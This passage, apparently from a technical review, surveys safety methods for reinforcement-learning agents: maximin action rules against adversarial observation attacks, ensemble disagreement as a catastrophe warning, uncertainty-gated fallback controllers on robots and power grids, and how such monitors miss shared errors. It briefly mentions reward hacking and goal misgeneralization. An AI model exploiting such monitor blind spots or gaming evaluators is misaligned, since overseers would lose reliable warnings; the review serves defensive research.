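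To separate the two, Venkatesh and colleagues created a variant called PB-GT (pessimistic behavior, greedy target). Like the original, it collects its training data under attack with the maximin rule, but it learns from the ordinary Bellman target. They then tested each agent's Q-values with both rules for choosing actions, giving four combinations. Comparing the two rules on the same Q-values isolates the effect of the rule. The effect of the learning target is harder to isolate, because the two agents also visited different states in training.

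The main test used a five-by-five grid and a lookup table instead of a network. The agent gets −1 for each step, +10 for reaching the gold and −10 for hitting the bomb, and an episode ends after 1,000 steps at the latest. The attacker can report any cell next to the agent's true one. They repeated the experiment with 500 random seeds and scored each agent by its worst result over 21 trained attackers and the case with no attacker. They also ran the swap on five seeds in a continuous version of the grid, with Q-networks and ε = 0.25.

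| Q-values | Test rule | Small grid, no attack | Small grid, worst case | Continuous grid, no attack | Continuous grid, search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | maximin | −687 | −744 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Pessimistic | greedy | −15 | −976 | 4.4 | −15.4 |
| PB-GT | maximin | −732 | −848 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| PB-GT | greedy | 7.45 | −950 | 4.6 | −17.0 |

On the continuous grid, the maximin rule did better under attack on all five seeds with either set of Q-values, and the pessimistic target added nothing measurable.

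On the small grid, maximin beat greedy in the worst case on 89.6% of seeds with the pessimistic Q-values and on 76.4% with PB-GT's. When both agents used maximin, the pessimistic Q-values won on 65.4% of seeds. Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the test rule, but the average gains are more even. Switching PB-GT from the greedy rule to maximin gains 102 points, and then switching to the pessimistic Q-values gains another 104. Under the greedy rule, though, the pessimistic Q-values are slightly worse than PB-GT's, so the pessimistic target helps on this grid only if the agent also uses maximin when it acts.

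The most direct evidence comes from CartPole, the pole-balancing task. Venkatesh and colleagues took five ordinary DQNs trained without attacks, froze their weights and changed only the rule for choosing actions. With ε = 0.05, the greedy rule averaged 291 out of 500 under random noise and 300 under an attack that searches the ε-ball at random. The maximin rule scored 500 on every seed in both cases. Further training under attack didn't improve on this. Agents with pessimistic training and the maximin rule averaged 484 and 459, while PB-GT with the greedy rule averaged only 131 and 134, worse than the ordinary DQNs with the same rule.

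### The price of the cautious rule

On the small grid, maximin can perform very badly when nobody is attacking. A standard agent scores about 7, but the fully pessimistic one averages −687, and about 70% of its episodes run to the 1,000-step limit. The problem is the maximin rule rather than the Q-values, since the greedy rule applied to the same Q-values reaches the gold in a typical episode. The agent's belief still contains three or four cells on average, and near the bomb that is enough to make every useful move look dangerous. On 268 of the 500 seeds, the pessimistic agent did worse with no attacker than against any of the 21 attackers.

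Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that an error of one cell is too large for a 25-cell map, but they haven't tested a larger one. The loss was mild on the continuous grid and absent on CartPole, and Sun and Zheng had reported small losses on Atari, such as 19.9 points instead of 21 in Pong. As one remedy, Venkatesh and colleagues propose using maximin only when the belief is large or the top actions are close, and the greedy rule otherwise. The agent knows both quantities before it moves, so they could also serve as a warning, though nobody has checked whether they predict failures.

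Agents need the memory to withstand attack. On the continuous grid, agents that trained and acted on the whole ε-ball, with no history, averaged −26.0 under attack over ten seeds, compared with −20.8 for undefended networks and 2.0 for agents with a belief. But these experiments computed the belief from an exact model of the environment. When Venkatesh and colleagues tried a learned belief on CartPole, the agent averaged only 132 even without an attacker.

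The tasks are very small, with observations of at most four numbers. Even so, with only 16 sample points from the belief, the maximin rule took about 1.1 milliseconds per action on CartPole, 34 times as long as the greedy rule. Unlike CARRL's bound, the result is not a guarantee, because a lower Q-value could lie between the sample points.

### Weak attackers make defences look strong

The results depend heavily on the attacker. The undefended network on the continuous grid scored 4.1 both with no attack and under a standard ten-step gradient attack, but −20.8 against an attacker that searched for observations leading to bad actions. On the small grid, the fully pessimistic agent faced attackers trained to beat it. It averaged −159 when they saw only the true cell and −435 when they could also see the agent's belief.

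Actor-critic agents show the same problem. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained six kinds of robust PPO agent and attacked each with 432 configurations of one learned attacker. The settings that did the most damage to one defence were often ineffective against another, so a test with a few attackers can easily miss the dangerous ones. They also retested the PPO version of the penalty behind SA-DQN, using 2,328 attackers of three types. On a simulated walking robot, the agent's reward fell from 6,129 to 401 under the worst attack. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues' walking agents still earned more than 2,000 under the strongest attack they tried. The new test used different code and a newer simulator, so not all of the difference is due to better attacks.

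### Caution learned in training

Training can still contribute if it changes what the agent is trying to achieve. The agents that Li and colleagues trained in 2026 maximize an exponential utility of the total reward X instead of its average:

(1/β) · log E[exp(βX)]

When β is negative, the agent is risk-averse. An even chance of 0 or 2 has an average of 1, but its utility at β = −0.5 is only about 0.76. Li and colleagues then computed guaranteed floors for smoothed agents, which choose actions by their Q-values. In a lunar landing simulation, the floors rose as the β used in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, but dropped at −0.8.

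A machine-repair problem suggests why. Repairing a worn machine costs 2, and waiting until it fails costs 5. A risk-averse agent repairs earlier, so a slightly wrong reading of the wear is less likely to change its decision, but an agent that is too risk-averse wastes money on repairs.

The derivation of the floors assumes that the attacker disturbs only the first observation. Li and colleagues take this assumption from earlier work and argue that a first error affects everything that follows, but they don't prove that the floors hold against an attacker who interferes again later. CROP's bounds allow for a disturbance at every step.

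### Changes that don't fit in the ball

All of these defences assume that the disturbance is no larger than ε. Ezgi Korkmaz has argued that this assumption leaves out much of the danger. In 2023 she altered Atari frames in more natural ways, such as changing their brightness and contrast, blurring them or rotating them, and found that Q-networks with ordinary training withstood these changes better than those with the best robust training of the time.

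Her *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method for examining the networks themselves. It searches for directions in which a tiny change to the frame alters the agent's choice, and tracks how they shift over time. Each direction is a pattern across the pixels, so it exposes a non-robust feature, one that the decision depends on but a person would not notice. The robust agents had a different set of directions, which fluctuated far more over time than those of ordinary agents.

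The objection that resistance to small changes need not carry over to large ones is mathematically sound. Brightening a picture by a tenth of the full scale moves every pixel by about 25 levels, while SA-DQN's penalty in the Atari tests covered changes of one level. Protection can fade quickly even when only the size of the disturbance grows. With a constant error in CartPole's pole sensors, the maximin rule scored 500 at ε = 0.05, 140 at 0.10 and 9 at 0.15. The greedy rule scored 17 at 0.15, which is not a meaningful difference. These figures come from two seeds.

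However, Zhang and colleagues found that their penalty raised the reward of PPO agents controlling a simulated humanoid even with no attacker, from about 5,270 to 6,620 in the better case. They hoped it would also help robots with imperfect sensors. CARRL helped against the pedestrian who deliberately walked into the robot's path. Neither result shows that robust training protects against natural changes in general, so an engineer who cares about those has to test for them separately.

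The maximin rule itself doesn't require the changes to be small. CARRL's Pong agent, for instance, allowed for a ball several pixels out of place. An engineer who expected someone to recolour the bricks in Breakout could add recoloured screens to the set of possible states. But if the network had never trained on such screens, its Q-values for them might again be guesses.

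## Ensembles that disagree before a fall into lava

CARRL and robust training both use a single network's Q-values, and neither shows whether those values are based on experience. Disagreement within an ensemble of networks trained separately on the same task gives some indication. Kenton and colleagues found that their DQN agents walked into lava on grids they had not seen in training, and tested whether an ensemble could prevent such failures or at least predict them.

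### Two kinds of uncertainty about a Q-value

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) contrasts epistemic uncertainty with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment and which more data can't reduce. Suppose an action gives a return of 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its Q-value is 1. An agent that has tried it twice and received 2 both times may estimate its Q-value as 2. After thousands of tries, the estimate settles near 1 and little epistemic uncertainty remains, but the next return is still equally likely to be 0 or 2.

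An agent with high epistemic uncertainty can slow down, ask for help or collect more data. More practice won't remove aleatoric uncertainty, so the engineer has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

An ordinary DQN outputs only an average return, so it measures neither kind. Distributional Q-networks such as C51 predict a spread of possible returns, and an ensemble of them can measure both. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses a formula that Clements and colleagues introduced in 2020. Each network describes the return by its quantiles, where θ_τ is the value that a fraction τ of returns should fall below. Then

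epistemic = average over τ of [variance of θ_τ across the networks]
aleatoric = variance over τ of [average of θ_τ across the networks]

Suppose one network predicts quantiles of 0 and 2 for an action and another predicts 0.4 and 2.4. Their predictions differ by 0.4 at each quantile, which gives a variance of 0.04 between the networks. The averaged quantiles are 0.2 and 2.2, which have a variance of 1, so nearly all the uncertainty about this action comes from chance.

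Most safety work uses simpler ensembles, in which each network outputs one Q-value per action and the variance across networks is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses the variance this way but notes that it can't by itself distinguish random noise from a real change in conditions.

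### Where the disagreement comes from

The networks in an ensemble usually share a design but start from different random weights. Their outputs become similar where training data are plentiful, but where data are scarce, they still depend on the starting weights and the order of each network's training examples. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes ensembles as the de facto gold standard for measuring uncertainty in deep learning, though their advantage narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated. The drawback is the computation needed to train and run every member.

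Dropout uses fewer resources than an ensemble because it needs only one network. It switches off random units on each training pass, which makes the network less dependent on any single unit. Engineers normally disable it after training, but if they leave it on, the network's output varies slightly from pass to pass, and the spread of outputs estimates epistemic uncertainty. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) tried both on an agent that moves along a line, using five separate networks for the ensemble and 20 passes through one Q-network for dropout. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* proposes another single-network method, which measures how badly a trained network predicts the output of a fixed random one.

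### Nine Q-networks and one cell of lava

In the lava grids, an agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering the lava and 0 if it did neither within 50 steps. Only entering the lava counted as a catastrophe. Kenton and colleagues trained agents on between 1 and 1,000 grids and tested them on unseen ones, with no further learning. In one version the agent saw the whole map, while in the harder version it started with a three-by-three view and uncovered the rest as it moved.

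The study compared a plain DQN with five modified agents. One used dropout to aid training, not to measure uncertainty. Two others each used nine separately trained DQNs. The first of these averaged the nine Q-values for each action and took the action with the highest average, while the second chose actions by a vote among the networks. The last two agents added a blocking classifier, or blocker, one to the single DQN and the other to the averaging ensemble.

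A blocker is a separate network that predicts whether an action will cause a catastrophe. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had studied blocking in *Trial without Error*, with a human who watches the agent and intervenes during training. Kenton and colleagues didn't need the human, because their agents could safely die in simulation. They recorded every state and action and whether a catastrophe followed, then trained the blocker on those records. In the tests, the blocker rejected any action it rated more than 50% likely to be catastrophic, and the agent tried its next-best action. If the blocker rejected every action, the episode ended.

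Most of the modified agents entered the lava less often than the plain DQN, even after training on very few grids. Catastrophes were fairly rare, occurring on very roughly one unseen grid in ten for the worst agents, but no modification eliminated them. Seeing the whole map helped agents reach the goal but made little difference to how often they died.

With more than 100 training grids, however, the DQN with a blocker solved fewer unseen grids than the DQN without one. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the blocker raised too many false alarms and ended some episodes that the agent would have completed. That might still be worthwhile in a real application, since stopping early is usually better than entering the lava.

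### How averaging stops a single bad estimate

Kenton and colleagues show one grid where moving left takes the agent straight into the lava. One of the nine networks gives that move its highest Q-value, so an agent using that network alone would have died. When the Q-values of all nine are averaged, a safe move has the highest value.

The correct value of stepping into the lava is −1. If eight networks estimate this correctly and a ninth wrongly estimates 0.8, the average is still −0.8. When the errors are independent and of similar size, averaging nine networks cuts the typical error to a third. This matters especially for a greedy agent, which always picks the action with the highest estimate and therefore tends to pick overestimated ones.

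For a closer case, suppose three networks for the toy car give driving values of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1, and all three give braking 0.6. The average for driving is 0.57, so the car brakes. A majority vote would choose driving, because two of the three networks rate it above braking. The vote ignores how low the third network's value for driving is.

The standard deviation of the three values is 0.34, which is large, but it played no part in the decision. If the third network had valued driving at 0.3, the average would have been 0.63 and the car would have driven on, even though the standard deviation would have been 0.25. The grid experiment therefore tested averaging as a way to prevent accidents, but not disagreement as a warning.

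### CoinRun and the warning in mid-air

Kenton and colleagues tested the warning in CoinRun, a platform game where the agent runs and jumps through generated levels. They used an ensemble of five PPO agents, which are actor-critic agents, not Q-networks.

Averaging did not significantly reduce catastrophes in CoinRun. In a blog post, OATML, the Oxford research group behind the work, suspects that this is because actions there have delayed effects. Each move in a grid takes effect at once, but a jump in CoinRun can take about five steps to land in the lava, and the agent can't change course in the air. The jump's success also depends on momentum from earlier steps. An averaged choice may follow one agent's preference at one step and another's at the next, producing a sequence of actions that none of the five would have chosen. For example, one agent might take a long run-up and jump, while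 another might stop at the edge. Either plan could work, but half a run-up followed by a jump could end in the lava. The averaging results alone can't confirm this explanation.

The disagreement was still useful for prediction. Each PPO agent estimates the value of the current state, and Kenton and colleagues combined the five estimates into a score:

U = αμ + βσ

Here μ is the mean of the estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are constants the engineer chooses. A monitor raises an alarm when U passes a threshold. If α is −1 and β is 1, low expected reward and strong disagreement both raise U. For driving the toy car, U is −0.57 + 0.34 = −0.23, compared with −0.57 if the networks had all given the mean as their estimate.

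They ran the ensembles on 1,000 unseen levels and used AUC to measure how well U predicted a catastrophe within the next step or the next ten steps. AUC is the probability that U is higher at a randomly chosen step before a catastrophe than at a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With 10 training levels and a one-step window, including σ gave a better AUC than using the mean alone. The benefit was smaller with a ten-step window, and also with agents trained on 200 levels. Catastrophes were much easier to predict one step ahead than ten.

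That pattern makes the warning less useful to someone who wants to intervene. One step before it lands in the lava, the agent is probably already in the air, and a human who takes over can do no more than the agent could. A ten-step window includes the decision to jump, but disagreement added less there. Even a good AUC over ten steps wouldn't prove that the warnings came in time, because an alarm one step before the landing also counts as correct. The experiment shows that disagreement can precede the harm, but not that it reliably appears early enough for someone to prevent it.

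When catastrophes are rare, a monitor can also raise more false alarms than useful ones. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 steps come shortly before a fall, and the monitor catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the harmless steps. It would raise 8 useful alarms and 99 false ones. The AUC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how often catastrophes occur.

### CARL: looking several steps ahead

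An agent can catch a danger that unfolds over several steps by predicting the consequences of a whole plan before starting it. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) introduces such an agent, called CARL. It has an ensemble of dynamics models, which are networks that predict the next state from the current state and action, and a planner that searches for a good sequence of actions. Unlike the similarly named CARRL, it has no Q-network.

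CARL first trains in a varied set of simulated environments, where catastrophes do no harm. In one task, it drives a car round a corner without touching the edge of the road, and the car's width changes between episodes. The agent never observes the width, so its models have to learn a range of possible outcomes. Each model also learns to predict the probability that an action leads to a catastrophic state.

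In a new environment, the planner imagines each candidate sequence A step by step. The estimated chance of catastrophe at a step is the share of models that predict one with a probability above some threshold. CARL adds these shares up over the sequence to get g(A), and scores the sequence as

R(A) − λ · g(A)

where R(A) is the predicted reward and λ sets how much caution the agent shows. If one of five models predicts a catastrophe at the second step of a plan and two predict one at the third, then g(A) is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The planner applies the penalty before it takes the first step, so it could reject a fatal jump while the agent is still on the ground. It then carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again. It also keeps training its models on what happens in the new environment.

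Zhang, Cheung and colleagues tested CARL on car driving, pole balancing, a simulated running robot and a robotic hand that rotates two balls. It outperformed other methods most when the new environment differed most from those in training. With a car twice as wide as the widest one in training, CARL was the only method that completed the turn. It slowed down and took the corner wide. In familiar environments, its caution slightly reduced its reward on the driving and pole tasks. With poles of 1.5 or longer, compared with a maximum of 0.8 in training, nearly every method failed in almost every episode, and CARL mainly delayed the failure.

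Another version made no explicit predictions of catastrophe and instead averaged only the worst half of the predicted rewards. On the running robot with a disabled front foot, it earned about 750, compared with about 1,400 for the version that predicted catastrophes and nearly 1,200 for an ordinary planner that kept learning. General pessimism about reward worked much less well than learning from labelled examples of the danger.

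CARL's models disagreed about the wide car because they had trained on cars of various widths and learned that the same steering could have different results. If every training car had been the same width, the models might all have predicted the same wrong path.

### When every network makes the same mistake

All the networks in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. In the toy example, the car should brake at d = 0.5 and m = 0.6. If all three networks learned to rely on the roadside marker, they might value driving at 1.08, 1.10 and 1.12. The average is 1.10, so the car drives, and the standard deviation is only 0.02. With α = −1 and β = 1, the warning score U is −1.08, far below the −0.23 of the state in which the car correctly braked, so the dangerous decision looks safer than the correct one.

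*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses the same problem for groups of judges that score a system's responses. It writes each judge's error as a shared part c plus an individual part u. Disagreement measures how far each judge's score is from the group's average, and subtracting that average cancels c. Averaging over more judges reduces the individual parts but leaves c unchanged. The paper concludes that scores and disagreement can't expose a shared error without an outside reference or further assumptions. For the car, that reference might be a record of what happened when it drove past misleading markers.

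Networks trained on the same data are likely to make the same errors. In Pong, the opponent's paddle would be an equally easy way for every member of an ensemble to track the ball. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) uses CoinRun because agents there can learn a wrong goal that coincides with the true one during training. Five agents trained on the same levels may well learn the same wrong goal.

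Networks trained on the same data can still learn different rules. Suppose the marker reading m always equals the distance d in the car's training data. Then 2d, 2m and d + m fit the data equally well, and networks with different starting weights may learn different combinations of d and m. Those networks would disagree as soon as m and d differed, which is when a warning is needed. The ensemble fails if the marker is so much easier to learn that every network relies on it alone.

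Even when networks do disagree, the amount of disagreement is hard to interpret. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that when many solutions fit a fixed dataset, the spread between networks reflects random differences in their starting weights. It calculates that doubling the scale of those weights would quadruple the variance, even with the same data. An alarm threshold tuned for one ensemble may therefore be useless for another.

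### Newer tests of disagreement against error

Direct tests on Q-networks are scarce, and the most favourable one comes from medicine. *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Q-Network Ensembles for Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* examined DQNs that detect abnormal patches in brain scans, and found that high uncertainty consistently coincided with regions where the networks were prone to error. This is encouraging, but classifying patches doesn't involve delayed danger, as a jump in CoinRun does.

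*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared 10 training runs of actor-critic agents, each with two Q-value networks, on each of 18 simulated control tasks. Early disagreement between the two networks in a single run strongly predicted how much the Q-values would differ between runs (R² = 0.77). So two networks may be able to replace a larger ensemble and use less compute. But this doesn't show that disagreement predicts errors, because separate runs can agree on a wrong value.

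Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, found that an ensemble's uncertainty can vanish where it should be high. They trained ten networks on a simple curve-fitting problem whose data came in separate clusters, and the networks agreed closely in the gaps between clusters, where they had no data. The remedy is to add a fixed random function to each network's output. Training cancels this function where there are data and leaves it in place elsewhere, provided the function varies enough from one input to the next.

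The remedy is harder to apply in Q-learning because the Bellman target contains the network's own estimates. If g is the random function, the target gains an extra γ · g(s′, a′) − g(s, a), which acts like an additional reward. Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore trained the average value and the random part separately. On a pole-swinging task with values learned for an actor-critic agent, this made the uncertainty track value errors more closely and flag rarely visited states better. They aimed to help agents explore and didn't test whether the uncertainty gives warning of accidents.

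The clearest negative result is about dynamics models. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three models to predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block, then changed the physics partway through a run. In familiar conditions, disagreement between the models ranked the physical errors of one-step predictions fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56. On a slippery floor, the error rose to 2.79 times its normal level while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its own. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting that left the physics unchanged raised disagreement more than any change in friction.

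None of the models detected the change in the floor because they all received the robot's own velocity as an input and ignored how the block had responded to earlier pushes, which was the only sign of it. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble wouldn't help, since its members would miss the change too. The gap between the predicted and the actual next frame did double on the slippery floor. A robot can compute that gap only after taking the step, which may be soon enough on a floor that stays slippery but is too late to prevent a single fatal jump.

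## Handing control to a fallback on robots and power networks

An alarm prevents an accident only if something acts on it, and nothing did in the CoinRun test. Other systems stop the agent or hand control to a simpler, more cautious fallback controller when the uncertainty estimate passes a threshold. Nearly all of these systems protect actor-critic agents, although some of the estimates that trigger the handover are Q-values.

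### A robot that learns to plug in a USB connector

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained a robot arm to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot on a motherboard. The arm learned by trial and error on the real hardware, so its mistakes could do real damage. Entering a forbidden zone on the motherboard or pressing too hard counted as a violation. Ten times a second, the agent proposes an action and a separate network, the safety critic, evaluates it. The critic learns a Q-value for danger, with violations in place of rewards:

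risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[ risk(s′, a′) ]

Here c is 1 if a violation occurs at this step and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, an unavoidable violation 20 steps away gives a risk of 0.82. In the USB task, a risk of 0.65 or more triggers the handover, so with a perfect critic the handover would come about four seconds before an unavoidable violation.

A real critic makes errors, so SEVI also estimates how well the training data support each prediction. An ensemble could provide this, but SEVI uses evidential regression, which needs only one pass through the network. For each state and action, the critic outputs four numbers: m, ν, α and β. The first is the predicted risk on a log-odds scale, where 0 means a risk of one half. The expected noise variance of a single observation is β/(α − 1), and ν acts as the number of observations behind the prediction. This gives

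epistemic uncertainty = β / (ν(α − 1))

The formula follows the usual rule that the variance of a mean is the noise variance divided by the number of measurements. For an action with a risk of 0.5 and a noise variance of 0.9, a ν of 10 gives an uncertainty of 0.09, and the arm carries out the action. If ν is 1, the uncertainty is 0.9, which exceeds the USB threshold of 0.45, so the fallback takes over even though the risk is below 0.65.

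The critic learns ν from a training loss that includes a penalty for combining a large ν with a wrong prediction. It does not count observations. No training example applies that penalty in places the robot has never visited, so ν could be large there by accident.

Shithil and Liu tested whether the uncertainty reflects the amount of training data, using a narrow space between two video ports where the arm gets stuck. They recorded 200 failures there and trained three new critics on 10% of them, three on 50% and three on all of them. All nine critics then evaluated the same 50 new failures over the 100 steps before the arm got stuck. Throughout those steps, uncertainty was lower for critics trained on more data. Epistemic uncertainty should behave this way, but every test run came from the same small space, so the experiment doesn't show that uncertainty would be high for a completely new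 kind of failure.

In a harder test, with unfamiliar objects near the slot and rearranged cables, the critic flagged 57% of the unsafe runs, compared with 82% in familiar conditions. It passed 91% of the safe ones. An ensemble of five critics flagged only 43% of the unsafe runs and took about three times as long to compute. On the real arm, SEVI's first alarm came on average 26% of the way through an episode. Shithil and Liu measured this from the start of the episode, so the figure doesn't show how much time remained before the violation.

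### What each trigger contributes

When SEVI rejects an action, a recovery policy moves the arm until the agent's proposed actions pass both thresholds again. Shithil and Liu trained this policy on 200 recordings of a person steering the arm away from near-failures. They compared gates that used risk alone, uncertainty alone, or both. The table gives the final agent's success rate and the number of unsafe events during training for two simulated tasks and the real one.

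| Task | Setting | No gate | Risk only | Risk and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a block from a stack | simulation | 67%, 270 events | 77%, 234 events | 81%, 154 events |
| Placing a nut on a peg | simulation | 52%, 450 events | 63%, 360 events | 67%, 310 events |
| Inserting a USB connector | real arm | 71%, 56 events | 66%, 32 events | 83%, 15 events |

On the real arm, adding uncertainty to the risk gate cut unsafe events by 53%. Across all three tasks, the combined gate allowed 23.5% fewer events than risk alone and 31.1% fewer than uncertainty alone. It makes sense that uncertainty was the weaker trigger, because the critic can be confident that an action is dangerous, and uncertainty alone would not trigger the fallback in that case. Most of the events came from the simulated tasks, with the real arm accounting for only 32 of the 626 under the risk-only gate.

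In a further test on the real arm, Shithil and Liu kept the agent and the thresholds fixed and changed only the gate. Adding uncertainty to the gate raised success from 64% to 82% with one type of recovery movement and to 83% with another, even though the agent was interrupted more often. Presumably this is because the arm gets another try when it backs away from a doubtful insertion. Even so, the full system averaged 15 unsafe events per three-hour session and has no formal guarantee.

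### Separating ignorance from chance

SEVI's uncertainty trigger responds only when the proposed action is poorly supported. By then the robot may be unable to change course, like the CoinRun agent in mid-jump. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a system that plans ahead to avoid unfamiliar situations. It uses a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short code and predicts how each action will change that code. In one example, a simulated car drives into a region that the training data never covered, and the model wrongly predicts that the car will jump to a safe place. A planner that relied on this prediction would classify the move as safe.

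To detect such errors, Seo and colleagues keep a single world model and train an ensemble of five or ten smaller networks to predict its next code. Each network outputs a mean and a spread. They measure disagreement with the Jensen–Rényi divergence:

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If the outcome depends on chance and every network predicts the same wide distribution, the average is that same distribution and u is 0. If each network assigns high probability to a different outcome, the average is much wider than any single prediction and u is large.

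Suppose one network predicts that a block will move 0 cm and another predicts 2 cm. If each prediction has a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, u is 0.68. If the standard deviation is 5 cm, u is only 0.02, because the predictions largely overlap. The variance of the two means is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

The distinction mattered in a simulated task where an arm pulls the middle block from a stack of three. With a filter based on the variance of the means, the arm failed in 18% of runs and ran out of time in another 28%. With one based on the divergence, it failed in 20% and ran out of time in 8%. It failed in 30% of runs with a filter that did not account for uncertainty, and in 41% with no filter.

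The planning uses a safety value:

V(s) = min{ margin(s), max V(s′) }

The maximum is over the available actions, and the margin is negative in a known failure or when u exceeds its threshold. V is therefore negative when even the best actions eventually lead to a failure or an unfamiliar situation. If the agent's action would lower V to a small safety margin or below, the filter replaces it with the action that keeps V highest. A variant of the DQN learned these values in the car task, and an actor-critic method learned them in the arm tasks.

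Seo and colleagues also tested the filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game of removing blocks from a tower without toppling it. They replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked the tower over. With the filter, 8% of the replays failed, compared with 82% with a filter that ignored uncertainty. This is strong evidence that the filter can stop dangerous actions. The test doesn't measure needless interruptions, because all 50 sequences were known to fail.

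### Choosing the threshold

In all these systems, a threshold set too low interrupts the agent needlessly, and one set too high lets failures through. In one version of the car task, the filter with its calibrated threshold recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, the filter recognised only 43% of unsafe states. When they lowered it by 0.3, the filter recognised 85% of safe states.

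They calibrated the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that here needs only familiar runs held back from training. For Jenga they used 30 such runs. They found the level that 90% of each run's uncertainty values stayed below, then set the threshold at the 28th smallest of these 30 levels. If a new run comes from the same conditions, there is at least a 90% chance that uncertainty will stay below the threshold in at least 90% of its steps. This limits false alarms but does not limit missed dangers, because the calibration included no unfamiliar runs.

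Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, calibrates the uncertainty threshold on bad outcomes instead. The actor-critic agent, which ran only in simulation, controls the generators, batteries and transformers of an electricity network. It has an ensemble of critics and measures epistemic uncertainty with the quantile formula that Clements and colleagues introduced. When uncertainty exceeds the threshold, an optimiser takes over and looks for the cheapest settings within the network's voltage and current limits.

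To set the threshold, Zhang collects states in which the agent does much worse than a reference policy and chooses what share of them the alarm may miss. With a 10% miss rate, the optimiser takes over in 75.8% of held-out episodes and removes 94.0% of the excess constraint cost, a penalty for overloads and unsafe voltages. With a 20% miss rate, it takes over in 61.5% of episodes and removes 88.0%. The chosen miss rate holds only for problems like those in the calibration set, such as sudden surges in demand and losses of solar power.

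A detector that recognises unfamiliar conditions also may not predict harm. Four standard novelty detectors recognised unusual episodes about as well as Zhang's ensembles did, with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.98, but their scores were, if anything, slightly lower in the episodes where the agent lost the most reward. The ensembles' uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.61 with lost reward, which made it much more useful for deciding when to hand control to the fallback.

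SEVI's thresholds come from 50 successful and 50 failed runs. Moving both thresholds by 20% changed the success rate by less than 5% on the USB task and less than 9% on the simulated tasks. Shithil and Liu don't report how the number of unsafe events changed, which matters more for safety.

### What a guarantee of detection requires

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* proposes a limit on missed detections that needs no examples of unfamiliar conditions. Its detector uses five networks trained to reconstruct each state from the one before it. Their errors tend to be large for changes that were rare in training. The method collects errors from familiar steps and sets a threshold so that a fraction δ of them fall below it. It raises an alarm when all five errors for a new step are at or above the threshold.

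The paper states that this detects unfamiliar steps at a rate of 1 − δ, provided the calibration set is large and representative of training. It relies on conformal prediction theory and gives no separate proof. But calibration on familiar steps supports conclusions only about familiar steps. With δ = 0.05 and a single network, about 95% of familiar steps would set off the alarm. Extending that rate to unfamiliar steps requires assuming that the network reconstructs them no better than familiar ones.

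Requiring all five errors to reach the threshold reduces false alarms but weakens the bound. Even under the extra assumption, each network might miss a different 5% of unfamiliar steps, so the guaranteed detection rate could fall to 75%. According to the paper, a high detection rate brings many false alarms. In its experiments with A2C agents on four simulated tasks, overall AUCs were between 0.76 and 0.88. An AUC summarises performance over all thresholds, so these results don't test the guaranteed detection rate at any particular threshold.

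### When the fallback can fail too

A needless handover can also be dangerous if the fallback is unreliable. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents to control simulated walking robots. A recovery controller took over whenever a robot left a preset safe region, regardless of uncertainty. On a robot called Ant, 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall, yet the method still produced 43 times fewer falls in training than ordinary PPO. But if the agent would have fallen in only 2% of the situations that triggered a handover, a fallback that fell in 8.7% of them would cause more falls than it prevented.

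Seo and colleagues propose that the robot should halt and ask for help if even the fallback's action is too uncertain. Halting suits a robot arm beside a Jenga tower better than a robot in mid-stride. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a four-legged robot that keeps walking when its depth camera becomes unreliable. They first trained a PPO agent in simulation with a map of the terrain, which they hid at random on ordinary ground so that the agent also learned to walk without it. They then trained a second network to imitate this agent using the depth camera. This network also estimates the uncertainty of its terrain predictions. The estimate feeds a gate that shuts out the camera when the reliability score falls below 0.5 and lets it back in only at 0.8, which prevents rapid switching.

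In simulation with badly corrupted images, the robot crossed ordinary terrain in 95% to 100% of trials. The success rate was 73% to 96% without the gate and the uncertainty estimate, and 0% without practice at walking blind, so most of the protection came from having a fallback skill. On the real robot, Wang and colleagues ran five trials for each combination of image fault, speed and ground. Nearly all succeeded, but the robot succeeded in only two of five trials with motion blur on stairs at 1 metre per second.

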